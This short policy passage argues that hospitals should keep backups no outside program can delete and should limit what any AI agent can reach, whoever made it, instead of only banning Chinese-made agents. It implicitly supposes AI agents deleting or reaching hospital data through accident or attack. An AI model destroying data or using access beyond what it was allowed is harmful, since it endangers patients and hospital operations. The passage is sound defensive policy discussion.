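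A regulator could require hospitals to keep backups that no outside program can delete, and to limit what any AI agent can reach, whoever made it. These rules would make sense after either an accident or an attack, so hospitals could adopt them before anyone settles which it was. But politicians would find it easier to ban Chinese agents from hospitals, which would place no limits on European or American developers.
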